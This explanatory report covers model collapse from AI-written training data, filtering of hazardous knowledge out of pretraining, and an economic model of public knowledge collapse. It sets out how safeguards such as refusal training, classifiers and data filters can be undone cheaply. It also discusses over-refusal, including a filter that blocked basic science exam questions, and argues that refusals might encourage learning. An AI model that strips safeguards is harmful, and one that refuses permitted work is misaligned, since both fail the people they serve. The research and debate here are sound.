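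A larger sample would miss fewer facts, but it could still miss the rarer ones. A sample of a million documents would almost certainly include the fact about the capacitor, but a fact that appears in one document in a million would have the same 37% chance of being left out.

The example leaves out a lot. Real models don't learn exact rates, and they can sometimes infer a fact that wasn't in their training data. People also often run them with settings that favour the most likely words, which makes rare facts even rarer in their output.

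### The experiment that started the dispute

The argument about capacitors is a version of one in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the paper that made model collapse widely known. The researchers also tested their argument on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained the model further on Wikipedia text. The model then read each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations.

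When each new language model was trained only on the previous model's output, the models got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation's training text also included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that indiscriminate training on AI output causes "irreversible defects". Their experiment supports this for a model that learns mostly from its predecessor's output. But the model they used, OPT-125m, is tiny by current standards, and no developer of a leading model would discard 90% or more of its human-written text. Their result when they kept 10% of the human-written text suggests that keeping some of it prevents most of the damage.

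### Adding to the old text instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep everything. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other, the researchers added them to the pile. Error rose with each generation when they replaced the stories, but stayed level or fell when they added them. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so even the starting data was synthetic.)

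The larger training set explains only part of this. When the researchers replaced the old stories with an equally large set of new ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a similar result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model that fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after 100 generations the error is 100 times that of the first model. If the data accumulates, generation number *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much:

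1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

The total therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error, however many generations follow.

In practice, training looks much more like adding AI-written text to existing data than replacing that data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and that the leading developers have already stored large amounts of older human text. Two of the four researchers also worked on the earlier paper, so they aren't neutral, but this point is hard to dispute. They add that developers may train on only a sample of the growing body of text. Error seems to level off in that case too, although nobody had proved that it must.

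However, a low average error doesn't guarantee that rare facts survive. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on a model that generates pictures of faces. When they kept all the data, the model still produced varied faces, but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. The amplifier's capacitor is a rare detail, like the glasses. The document that mentions it would stay in the training data, but would make up a shrinking share of it.

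Schaeffer and colleagues make the same distinction in their forecast. They don't expect average performance to collapse, but they expect models to lose some rare data, and say it's unclear how much or how fast. In a simple model like the one with the capacitor, they calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This is reassuring about total collapse, but much less so about the loss of rare facts, such as one that appears on only three web pages.

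### Filtered and rewritten text

Part of the remaining dispute is over how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in 28 papers. Dohmatob and colleagues use one in which a model has collapsed if synthetic data leaves it worse than real data would have, even if its error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a similar definition, comparing each model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. This comparison is useful if human text is running short, because it measures how much the missing text would have improved the model.

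*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training stays stable if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold.

The kind of synthetic text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared over 1,000 models trained on different mixtures of web text and AI text. When a third of the mixture was web pages that an AI had rephrased, models reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than on web text alone. Textbooks that an AI had written from a few keywords were much less useful, and mixtures with them showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. A likely reason is that a rephrased page keeps the facts of the original, whereas an AI-written textbook contains only what the AI had already learned. The study covered a single round of training, so it can't show what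 happens after several.

Developers also check synthetic text before they use it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with an image model trained on only 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output, using a filter to remove bad images. The final model drew digits about as clear as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real examples. Without the filter, the images degenerated. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites other work in which checked synthetic data beat even the full human-written dataset.

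But Yi and colleagues also show that the model drifts towards whatever the checker accepts as correct. If the checker is imperfect, the early gains level off and may reverse. This is a small problem for programming or mathematics, where a computer can run the code or check the proof, but a bigger one for the amplifier, because a checker with no information about the unusual capacitor may well reject the correct answer.

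*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that language models, too, can be damaged unevenly by repeated training on synthetic data, getting better at what they already do well and worse at what they do badly. Its example is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics problems.

In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the AI company PleIAs and several universities trained small models entirely on AI-written text generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The models performed nearly as well as others of similar size that had trained on at least 80 times as much text. They did noticeably worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, because the articles didn't cover it. The team had already added 8,698 specialised articles on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps found in testing. Models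 can evidently learn the same facts much more efficiently from synthetic text, but someone still has to write the articles it is generated from.

### How much of the web AI has written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the best recent estimate of how common AI text is on the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

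| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central sites, by links | 11.6% |
| Least central sites, by links | 27.5% |

A developer that wants human text can therefore give more weight to text from universities, governments and well-known institutions. That would preserve knowledge of textbook chemistry better than knowledge of hobby electronics, since the least central group includes personal sites, where someone might describe how to repair an old amplifier.

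Pew's figure is much lower. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages from July 2026, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Pew used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors. Visokay and colleagues note that Pew didn't correct for the detector's errors, but their own figure may also be higher because it counts lighter editing. Until someone reconciles the two estimates, it is safest to say that AI has written or edited somewhere between a tenth and a third of English pages.

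The share of new articles written by AI may have stopped growing. The marketing firm Graphite found that it reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release and has stayed at around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The AI-written share of all pages can still rise. For example, if 10 of the 100 pages in an archive are by AI and the archive gains 20 more, half of them by AI, the AI share rises from 10% to 17%.

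These percentages don't show that people are writing less. If people publish 100 articles a year and AI adds 100 more, the human share drops to half, but readers and developers lose only the time spent sorting them. An AI-edited page can also contain new human knowledge, for example if a retired engineer asks a chatbot to tidy up a repair guide. The evidence that people have stopped writing comes from places like Stack Overflow, and so far it is strong only for programming.

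### Sites that block or charge AI crawlers

Developers can also lose access to existing human text. Companies collect web pages with crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically, and a site can use a file called robots.txt to ask them to stay out. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited these files and the terms of service of sites whose text is used in popular training datasets. It found a rapid rise in restrictions during 2023 and 2024, with OpenAI's crawlers restricted most often, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026).

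Blocking AI crawlers is now common among news publishers but less so elsewhere. The data-collection company HasData found that 56.4% of news publishers block at least one AI crawler, compared with 10.3% of leading sites in general. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that 41.3% of the sites it checks block Common Crawl. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026*, another industry survey, found that 64% of newspaper sites and 26% of distance-learning sites name an AI crawler in a blocking rule. The distance-learning figure probably matters more for technical knowledge, because newspapers seldom publish technical explanations.

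A robots.txt file is only a request, and crawlers don't always obey it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can enforce a block. It reported that the share of its customers' sites reached by GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, fell from 35% to 29% in a year as more sites blocked it.

Cloudflare has also tried to make AI companies pay. In July 2025 it began testing a system that let sites charge crawlers for each visit (*Introducing Pay Per Crawl*). A year later it announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers on pages with adverts unless the owner allowed them (The Next Web, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline*, 2026). It also planned to pay publishers according to how often AI companies use their work, because a company can crawl a page once and use it a thousand times (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

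A hobby forum funded by adverts might therefore drop out of future training data without its owner choosing to remove it. People can still read the forum, but the text that remains open to crawlers may contain a larger share of AI writing if people who care about their own work are more likely to block crawlers.

### What a licence can't buy

AI companies can pay for access to human-written text. Publishers and AI companies signed more than 50 major licensing agreements in a year, according to Cloudflare's count in IT Brief New Zealand. An archive like Stack Overflow's is valuable because it holds millions of human answers, most written before ChatGPT. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies that collected such text early have a "first mover advantage".

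But an archive licensed today won't cover bugs in software that comes out next year. A model may be able to diagnose those bugs from the documentation or by running the code, but it can't work out that a new voltage regulator tends to fail after two summers in a hot attic. Somebody has to own one, notice the fault and tell other people.

Licensing could encourage people to write new answers if the money reached them. A publisher that earns more when an AI company uses its articles has a reason to commission more of them. Volunteers on a forum get no financial incentive to write unless the site shares the payment.

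### Live search, bought data and private chats

A model that looks something up on the web may need only one good page, which helps with rare and new facts. The knowledge also stays public, because anyone can open the same page. In 2025, sites blocked these visits less often than they blocked crawling for training data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that about 6% of websites disallowed the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to fetch pages for users, while 9.5% disallowed Common Crawl's crawler.

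That gap may be closing, because under Cloudflare's 2026 plan the default block on pages with adverts also covers agents that act for a user, according to *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*. Live search is also limited to repairs that someone has published.

Developers can also pay chemists or engineers to write questions and answers. This is probably the best way to fill a gap that a company knows about, but it's less useful for problems that only appear when thousands of people use a product. The public can get these answers only through that company's assistant, and can't read them in full or correct them. *It's All Training* notes that leading developers don't publish any of the datasets they build from their own models either. Even ordinary web pages can become semi-private, since some news sites block all the popular AI crawlers except those of one company that has a licence.

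Private chats are the most interesting of the three because they contain problems as people meet them. Shumailov and colleagues expect data on people's interactions with models to become more valuable as AI text fills the web. If a user tries a suggested fix and replies that it worked, the company gets evidence that the model couldn't have produced on its own. But many people close the window without replying, so the company may never find out which answer was right.

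Chats are also personal. A company that trains on them should try to stop the model from repeating details that came from only one user, but those details may include rare technical facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists privacy among the things that limit how well models represent rare knowledge. The company also keeps whatever it learns from chats, just as it keeps the data it buys.

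### Lost facts and missing facts in deployed models

There is no direct evidence that the leading assistants have lost rare facts because of AI-written training data. Their average scores have risen while AI text has spread across the web, which is strong evidence against general collapse. It is weaker evidence about rare facts, because an average can rise while accuracy on rare facts falls. Suppose a test has 950 common questions and 50 rare ones. If a new model's score rises from 80% to 90% on the common questions but falls from 40% to 20% on the rare ones, its overall score rises from 78% to 86.5%.

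Badhe and colleagues argue that current tests hide problems with rare knowledge in this way. They describe many ways in which models lose or distort this knowledge, but most would exist even if people had written every page on the web. To show that AI-written text is responsible, researchers would need to ask successive models the same questions about rare knowledge and rule out other changes in training.

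Every model's training data ends on some date, and the model has no information about later events unless it looks them up. A separate worry is that newer models will learn less about the final year of their training data than earlier models learned about theirs. Researchers could test this by asking each model about software released in the year before its data ends. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the evidence is indirect and comes mainly from the collapse in the number of programming questions posted publicly.

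Facts missing from the archive are probably a more serious problem for technical knowledge than facts a model has lost. A developer that discovers its model has lost the fact about the amplifier's capacitor can give the archived page more weight in training. It can't do this for the voltage regulator's fault if the people who noticed it mentioned it only in private chats with a rival's assistant.

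## Models trained without hazardous knowledge

Developers deliberately leave some gaps in a model's knowledge by filtering hazardous material out of its training data. They usually filter material on biological and chemical weapons and, more recently, hacking. Ideally, the resulting models know less about the dangerous subject and just as much about everything else, but this is difficult to achieve with dual-use subjects like virology.

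### How filtering works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe the method in unusual detail. It has five steps:

1. **Choose a topic.** They chose biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a stand-in, they used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are related to such weapons but harmless in themselves.
2. **Flag documents with a word list.** A language model drew up 6,178 technical terms from relevant papers. Any document with at least two of them counted as suspect, which was true of 8.4% of the web pages.
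3. **Check the suspects with a classifier.** A small AI model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the suspect documents and clears those that look harmless. The strictest version of the filter skips this step.
4. **Remove the rest and train.** O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. These are small models by current standards.
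5. **Test the result.** They compared each filtered model with one trained on unfiltered text, both on the hazardous subject and on ordinary ones.

On a set of labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The list includes "microcephaly" and "aedes albopictus", a mosquito that can spread the Zika virus. Zika can cause microcephaly in newborns, so a public health page warning pregnant women about it could easily contain both terms. The strictest filter would remove that page from the training data.

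### Two experiments from 2025

The table shows results for three of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Random guessing would score 25% on both hazardous-biology tests. In the second, the model couldn't compare the possible answers, which makes the right one harder to guess.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 36% | 56% |
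| Word list only | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Word list, plus the classifier in the final stage of training | 34% | 27% | 58% |

The third model lost about half of its advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice test, and most of it when the options were hidden. Its general ability didn't decline. It rose slightly, but mostly because of one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so the rise isn't good evidence that filtering makes models better.

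Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers used a classifier to score every training document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and trained a "medium" sized model on the rest. Filtering lowered the model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, programming and prose didn't drop significantly.

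It is hard to predict which classifier will filter training data well. Of Anthropic's classifiers, the one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on AI-written documents. But when Chen and colleagues used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real web pages differed too much from the AI-written documents.

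The unfiltered models in both experiments answered well under half of the hazardous questions correctly, so the results show that filtering can remove textbook facts from a weak model. They are much weaker evidence that filtering can remove the ability to give expert advice, which is what worries developers about their best models.

### What else the models lose

Honest users would notice a careless filter first in chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in these subjects, though at the threshold they chose, performance didn't drop significantly in either.

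The effect on knowledge of infectious disease is harder to judge, because O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology at high-school and college level but left out virology, which overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. Those questions also cover material that many people have good reason to know. One asks which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a student of gene therapy would have to learn. So part of the drop in the "hazardous" score is a loss of useful knowledge.

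Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured losses in a neighbouring subject more directly. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping biology. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on US medical licensing questions. Compared with unfiltered models, they did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. Removing only the medical words and phrases harmed biology performance less than removing whole documents.

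In another experiment, filtering the training data weakened models in an unhelpful area. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use these models to predict the effects of mutations, among other things. Some developers already leave viral sequences out of the training data.

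Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data, and performance on other proteins hardly changed. For viruses, they compared the largest model's predictions about mutations with laboratory results. The correlation fell by 0.34 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV (six datasets), but by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza (nine datasets). On this evidence, the filter would hinder someone studying HIV far more than someone trying to alter a flu virus. One likely reason is that the unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, so the correlation had the most room to fall there.

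None of these experiments gives a separate score for toxicology or pesticide chemistry. A general chemistry test has too few questions on either subject to measure how much a model knows about it.

### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in October 2026, is a rare case in which a company published figures for a leading model with and without the security material it removed from training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made the model by training an existing one, Kimi K3, much further. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot then noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced this to security material in two later stages of training, removed it from both, and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

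The company measured the effect on its own test, in which a model has to break into real software, such as the Linux kernel, through recently disclosed flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

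The model trained with the security material scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor. Removing the material lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain, so the released, filtered model is still far better at hacking than its unfiltered predecessor. The effect of removal looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but an attacker who can try many targets may not mind failing at one in five.

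This doesn't show that filtering fails in general. Moonshot started from a finished model, so whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in its original training remained. Experiments that filtered training data from the start found larger effects in larger models. Rathi and Radford estimate that their largest filtered model was as weak in medicine as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power.

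But filtered and unfiltered models can both improve even as the gap between them widens. When Maiwald and colleagues made their models larger, the filtered ones still got better at predicting viral mutations, improving about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones. Some ability evidently carries over from subjects that the filter doesn't remove.

How much carries over probably depends on the subject. A model can't work out from general reading which drug treats a rare infection. But finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding programs, and a developer that wants a good coding model can't remove that understanding. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may overlap too much with ordinary knowledge for a developer to remove one and keep the other. If so, filtering will work best on specific facts, and it will affect broader skills less as models become more capable.

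Honest users lose the same 9.5 points as attackers. Moonshot itself argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

### A gap compared with a refusal

A model that refuses a question may well be able to answer it, so the developer can relax the restriction, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology filter and later offered vetted scientists a version with fewer limits. Leaving material out of training is much harder to undo. Every copy of the model lacks that knowledge until somebody trains that copy further on the missing material.

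A gap in a model's knowledge can also be harder to notice than a refusal, because someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, one replied that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease, and another that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Models this small make many mistakes even without filtering, but the filtered ones made far more.

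Developers can reduce this problem by teaching a filtered model to refuse questions on the missing subject. This worked when Rathi and Radford removed only the medical words. The model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, and still answered ordinary ones. The training worked badly when they removed whole documents, because the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

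A user can often fill a gap in a model's knowledge by giving it something to read. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract along with each question. An assistant that can search the web could presumably find and read the relevant paper for a student, as long as somebody has published it and the assistant can open it. Filtering therefore makes people more dependent on the older sources, which is a reason to worry if those sources are shrinking.

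Someone with bad intentions can use the same workaround. O'Brien and colleagues blocked it with circuit breaking, a kind of extra training that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text. Their models then answered poorly even when given the abstract. Honest users of such a model would lose the workaround too.

Some researchers are trying to combine the strengths of filtering and refusal. One idea is to confine the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model, which the developer can remove from the public version and keep for trusted users. Anthropic is studying one such method, GRAM, but hasn't used it in Claude. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes leaving the knowledge in and training the model to reveal it only after a special marker that the developer's system inserts. That could suit a model people reach through a company's servers, but it offers little protection for an open-weight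 model, because anyone who runs the model can insert the marker.

Users can rarely find out what a developer has removed. OpenAI said it filtered its open-weight model's training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). But O'Brien and colleagues point out that no leading developer had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive". Developers also filter for different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for pornography and personal data but leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

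A gap in knowledge can spread to models whose developers didn't choose it. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that anyone who filters a public dataset also influences other models trained on it, without their developers' knowledge. The paper is mainly about political censorship, but the same would happen if someone removed information about pesticides from a chemistry dataset without saying so.

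### The case for filtering open-weight models

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is one of several safeguards for a model that runs on a company's servers, but users can easily remove the others from an open-weight model. They can delete a separate safety classifier, and can undo refusal training with a few hundred steps of further training. The developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. But removing these safeguards doesn't expose material that the model never learned.

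O'Brien and colleagues tested how long this protection lasts by training their filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by other methods. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly eroded the protection from circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. Companies and hobbyists often retrain open models for harmless reasons and could remove a safeguard by accident. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

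Filtering could even improve public access. If a model's weights would otherwise stay private, a filtered release gives people nearly everything in the model, with no company deciding which of their questions to answer. The model may also need fewer crude refusals, such as those that hinder antivenom researchers.

But the protection is limited. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's lost abilities for less than $80 of computing time, and they estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Neither figure includes the cost of getting suitable text or sequences to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think getting this data could be the real obstacle, since the dataset and test they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. For viral proteins, the data is hardly an obstacle, because most of the sequences are in public databases.

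Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest that society may also need to control access to the models, or to the data people would use to retrain them. Restricting the data would make filtering harder to reverse, but it would also take the knowledge out of the public archive, where scientists who have never used an AI model now read it for free.

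## An economic model of collapsing public knowledge

A fault like the voltage regulator's becomes public knowledge only if somebody investigates it and tells other people. That takes effort, and good advice from an assistant makes the effort less necessary. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models where this could lead. The paper is purely theoretical, so its results follow from assumptions, not measurements. In its worst outcome, knowledge collapse, the general knowledge that people share disappears completely, even though AI still gives everyone accurate personal advice.

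Peterson had already used the phrase in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* for a different process, in which AI output tends towards the most common ideas and people who rely on it lose sight of the rest. In the newer model, knowledge disappears because people make less effort to learn.

### Two kinds of knowledge

General knowledge, such as how databases store records, helps everyone who faces a certain kind of problem. Context-specific knowledge, such as why one company's database crashed last night, concerns one person's situation. Each makes the other more valuable. An engineer needs to know how databases work to make much use of a crash log, but that knowledge alone won't reveal which setting a colleague changed yesterday.

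The model goes further and assumes that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge. That seems too strong for simple problems, since a beginner can buy the resistor an assistant recommends without having heard of Ohm's law. The assumption is more realistic when people have to interpret the advice or notice that it is wrong.

People often acquire both kinds of knowledge together. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system and also learns something about the software that could help others. But the engineer benefits mostly from the fix and very little from writing it up for strangers. Economists call the effect on those strangers an externality. In the model, each person's contribution to public knowledge is so small that nobody considers it when deciding how hard to study.

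Personal advice from AI removes much of the reason to study. Suppose an hour reading the manual would raise the engineer's chance of finding the fault from 50% to 80%. If an assistant's advice already gives them an 85% chance, the same hour might raise it only to 90%. Skipping the manual is then sensible, but the engineer learns less about databases and has less to tell anyone else.

General explanations have the opposite effect. If an assistant teaches the engineer how databases work, the engineer gains more from reading the crash log. The paper's warning is about "agentic AI", meaning systems that give recommendations for one person's situation, though the same chatbot can also give general explanations.

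### How public knowledge grows and goes out of date

The model treats public knowledge as an estimate of something that keeps changing. Its precision, X, is higher when the estimate is likely to be closer to the truth. From one period to the next, X follows this rule:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

Here E is everyone's combined effort and λ is how much public knowledge each unit of effort adds, so λE is the total added. Σ² is how fast the world changes, and as it changes, old knowledge becomes less accurate.

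With Σ² = 0.5 and λE = 1, X stays at 1 if it starts there. Effort raises it to 2, the right-hand side is then 1/2 + 0.5 = 1, and X returns to 1. If AI advice leads people to halve their effort, λE drops to 0.5. In the next period, the right-hand side is 1/1.5 + 0.5, or about 1.17, so X falls to 0.86. It then falls by less each period until it settles at about 0.78.

A general judgement counts as good if it lands within one unit of the truth. The chance of that is 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The chance is about 68% when X is 1 and 62% when X is 0.78. So halving effort lowers the chance by about six percentage points, provided effort doesn't fall any further.

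If the world didn't change, Σ² would be 0 and public knowledge could never decline under this rule. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about software than about basic chemistry. The rule leaves out other ways to lose knowledge, such as when a forum shuts down and its archive is lost.

### One stable outcome or two

Effort to learn would probably fall further. When general knowledge gets worse, people gain less from studying their own problems because they are less able to apply what they find. They then study less, which reduces public knowledge again.

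Whether the decline in public knowledge stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how much people cut back when extra effort becomes less rewarding. If the payoff falls by 10%, people with an elasticity of 1 cut their effort by 10%, and people with an elasticity of 4 cut it by about 34% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In the model, collapse can become a stable outcome only if the elasticity is above 4.

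The threshold of 4 comes from the case where public knowledge is already scarce. If X falls to a quarter of an already tiny value, the chance of a good general judgement roughly halves, and so does the payoff from effort. The smaller stock also takes only about a sixteenth as much effort to maintain. With an elasticity of 4, effort falls to (1/2)⁴, which is also a sixteenth. If the elasticity is lower, people still make more than enough effort to maintain what is left, and knowledge recovers, but if it is higher, they make too little and the remaining knowledge disappears.

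A simplified calculation shows the difference. It keeps Σ² at 0.5, starts from λE = 1 at X = 1, and ignores that each extra hour of study usually helps less than the last. The first column shows people's effort at any given level of public knowledge, compared with before AI.

| Effort compared with before AI | Elasticity of 2: X settles at | Elasticity of 6: X settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1, or 0 if X starts below 0.32 |
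| 90% | 0.95 | 0.86, or 0 if X starts below 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0 |

With the lower elasticity, public knowledge declines gradually. With the higher one, a community at first has two possible stable outcomes, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts. Once advice has cut effort below about 83% of its old level, the good outcome no longer exists. Just before that point, X still settles at around 0.6, so a community could seem to be coping quite well until shortly before the collapse.

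Even with an elasticity below 4, public knowledge declines as AI advice becomes more accurate. It approaches zero as the advice approaches perfection, but stays above zero at any accuracy an AI could have.

### Better advice and worse decisions

More accurate advice helps people immediately but leaves them with somewhat less general knowledge later. As advice improves, the immediate gain shrinks because there is less left to correct, and the loss grows because each further decline in general knowledge hurts more when there is less of it. Under a mild technical condition, people's long-run welfare therefore rises with the accuracy of advice up to some point and then falls.

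Everyone in the model makes the best choice for themselves, but they end up worse off because everyone else has also stopped contributing. Near the point of collapse, better advice can leave people less informed about their own situation, because they lose more by studying less than they gain from the advice.

Better pooling of what people learn always helps. If AI halves everyone's effort but twice as many people share their findings, λE and X both return to 1. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as ways to pool knowledge. This is a good economic argument for keeping sites like Stack Overflow running.

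But pooling knowledge can't keep up with improvements in AI forever. In very large communities, the AI accuracy at which knowledge collapses grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share, so each tenfold increase in that number raises the threshold by the same amount.

### Limiting accuracy on purpose

Acemoglu and colleagues also examine a more drastic remedy, in which a regulator deliberately makes personal advice less accurate by adding random errors. Under the best policy of this kind, the regulator first suspends personal advice, so that people study for themselves until public knowledge recovers. The regulator then allows advice again, but permanently caps its accuracy at the level best for long-run welfare.

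In the paper, a community that still has plenty of public knowledge can skip the moratorium, although the Stone Center's summary says that both phases are generally necessary. A moratorium can also come too late. In the example with an elasticity of 6, even a total ban on AI advice would not rescue a community whose X had fallen below 0.32.

The calculation understates the harm a moratorium would do. It counts only average welfare over an unlimited future, so thirty years without useful medical advice would not affect the result. People in the model also know how inaccurate the advice is and allow for it, but real patients often can't tell, so random errors in advice about a severe headache could kill someone.

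The cap would also be hard to set. Where collapse is possible, the best precision for very large communities is more than 80% of the precision at which knowledge collapses. A regulator who set the cap 25% above the best precision would therefore cause a collapse.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that governments could impose such a cap, because no company wants to make its own product worse and a country that leads in AI has little interest in a treaty that holds it back. They think rules for particular professions are more feasible, and prefer to strengthen the institutions that check and share human knowledge. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), which uses a related model, suggests a tax on AI instead, to make up for the damage that AI-written data does to later models. But it recommends a subsidy if a few companies dominate the industry.

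### What this implies for refusals

The AI in the model never refuses to answer, and only its accuracy varies. The closest equivalent to a refusal is the moratorium, which suggests that a refusal could do some good. A programmer whose assistant won't diagnose a bug may read the documentation, work out the cause and post it online.

This works only if there is something to read. In the model, the payoff from effort is proportional to the chance of a good general judgement. That chance is 68% at X = 1 but 18% at X = 0.05, so the payoff from studying is about a quarter as large. If the software is too new to have any public threads, the programmer may give up.

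The effect of a refusal also depends on the kind of question. Fable 5's launch filter refused many exam questions on basic science, which ask for general knowledge. Under the economic model, withholding general knowledge makes people's own study less worthwhile. A refusal is more likely to increase effort if it withholds a ready-made solution to one person's problem but leaves the general explanation available. If another assistant gives the answer a minute later, the refusal hardly affects effort.

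The model also assumes that people go back to studying as soon as the advice stops. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people that cast some doubt on this. After about ten minutes of AI help with tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, people who lost access did worse than those who had never had it, and gave up more often. The trials were too short to show whether persistence recovers after a week or a month.

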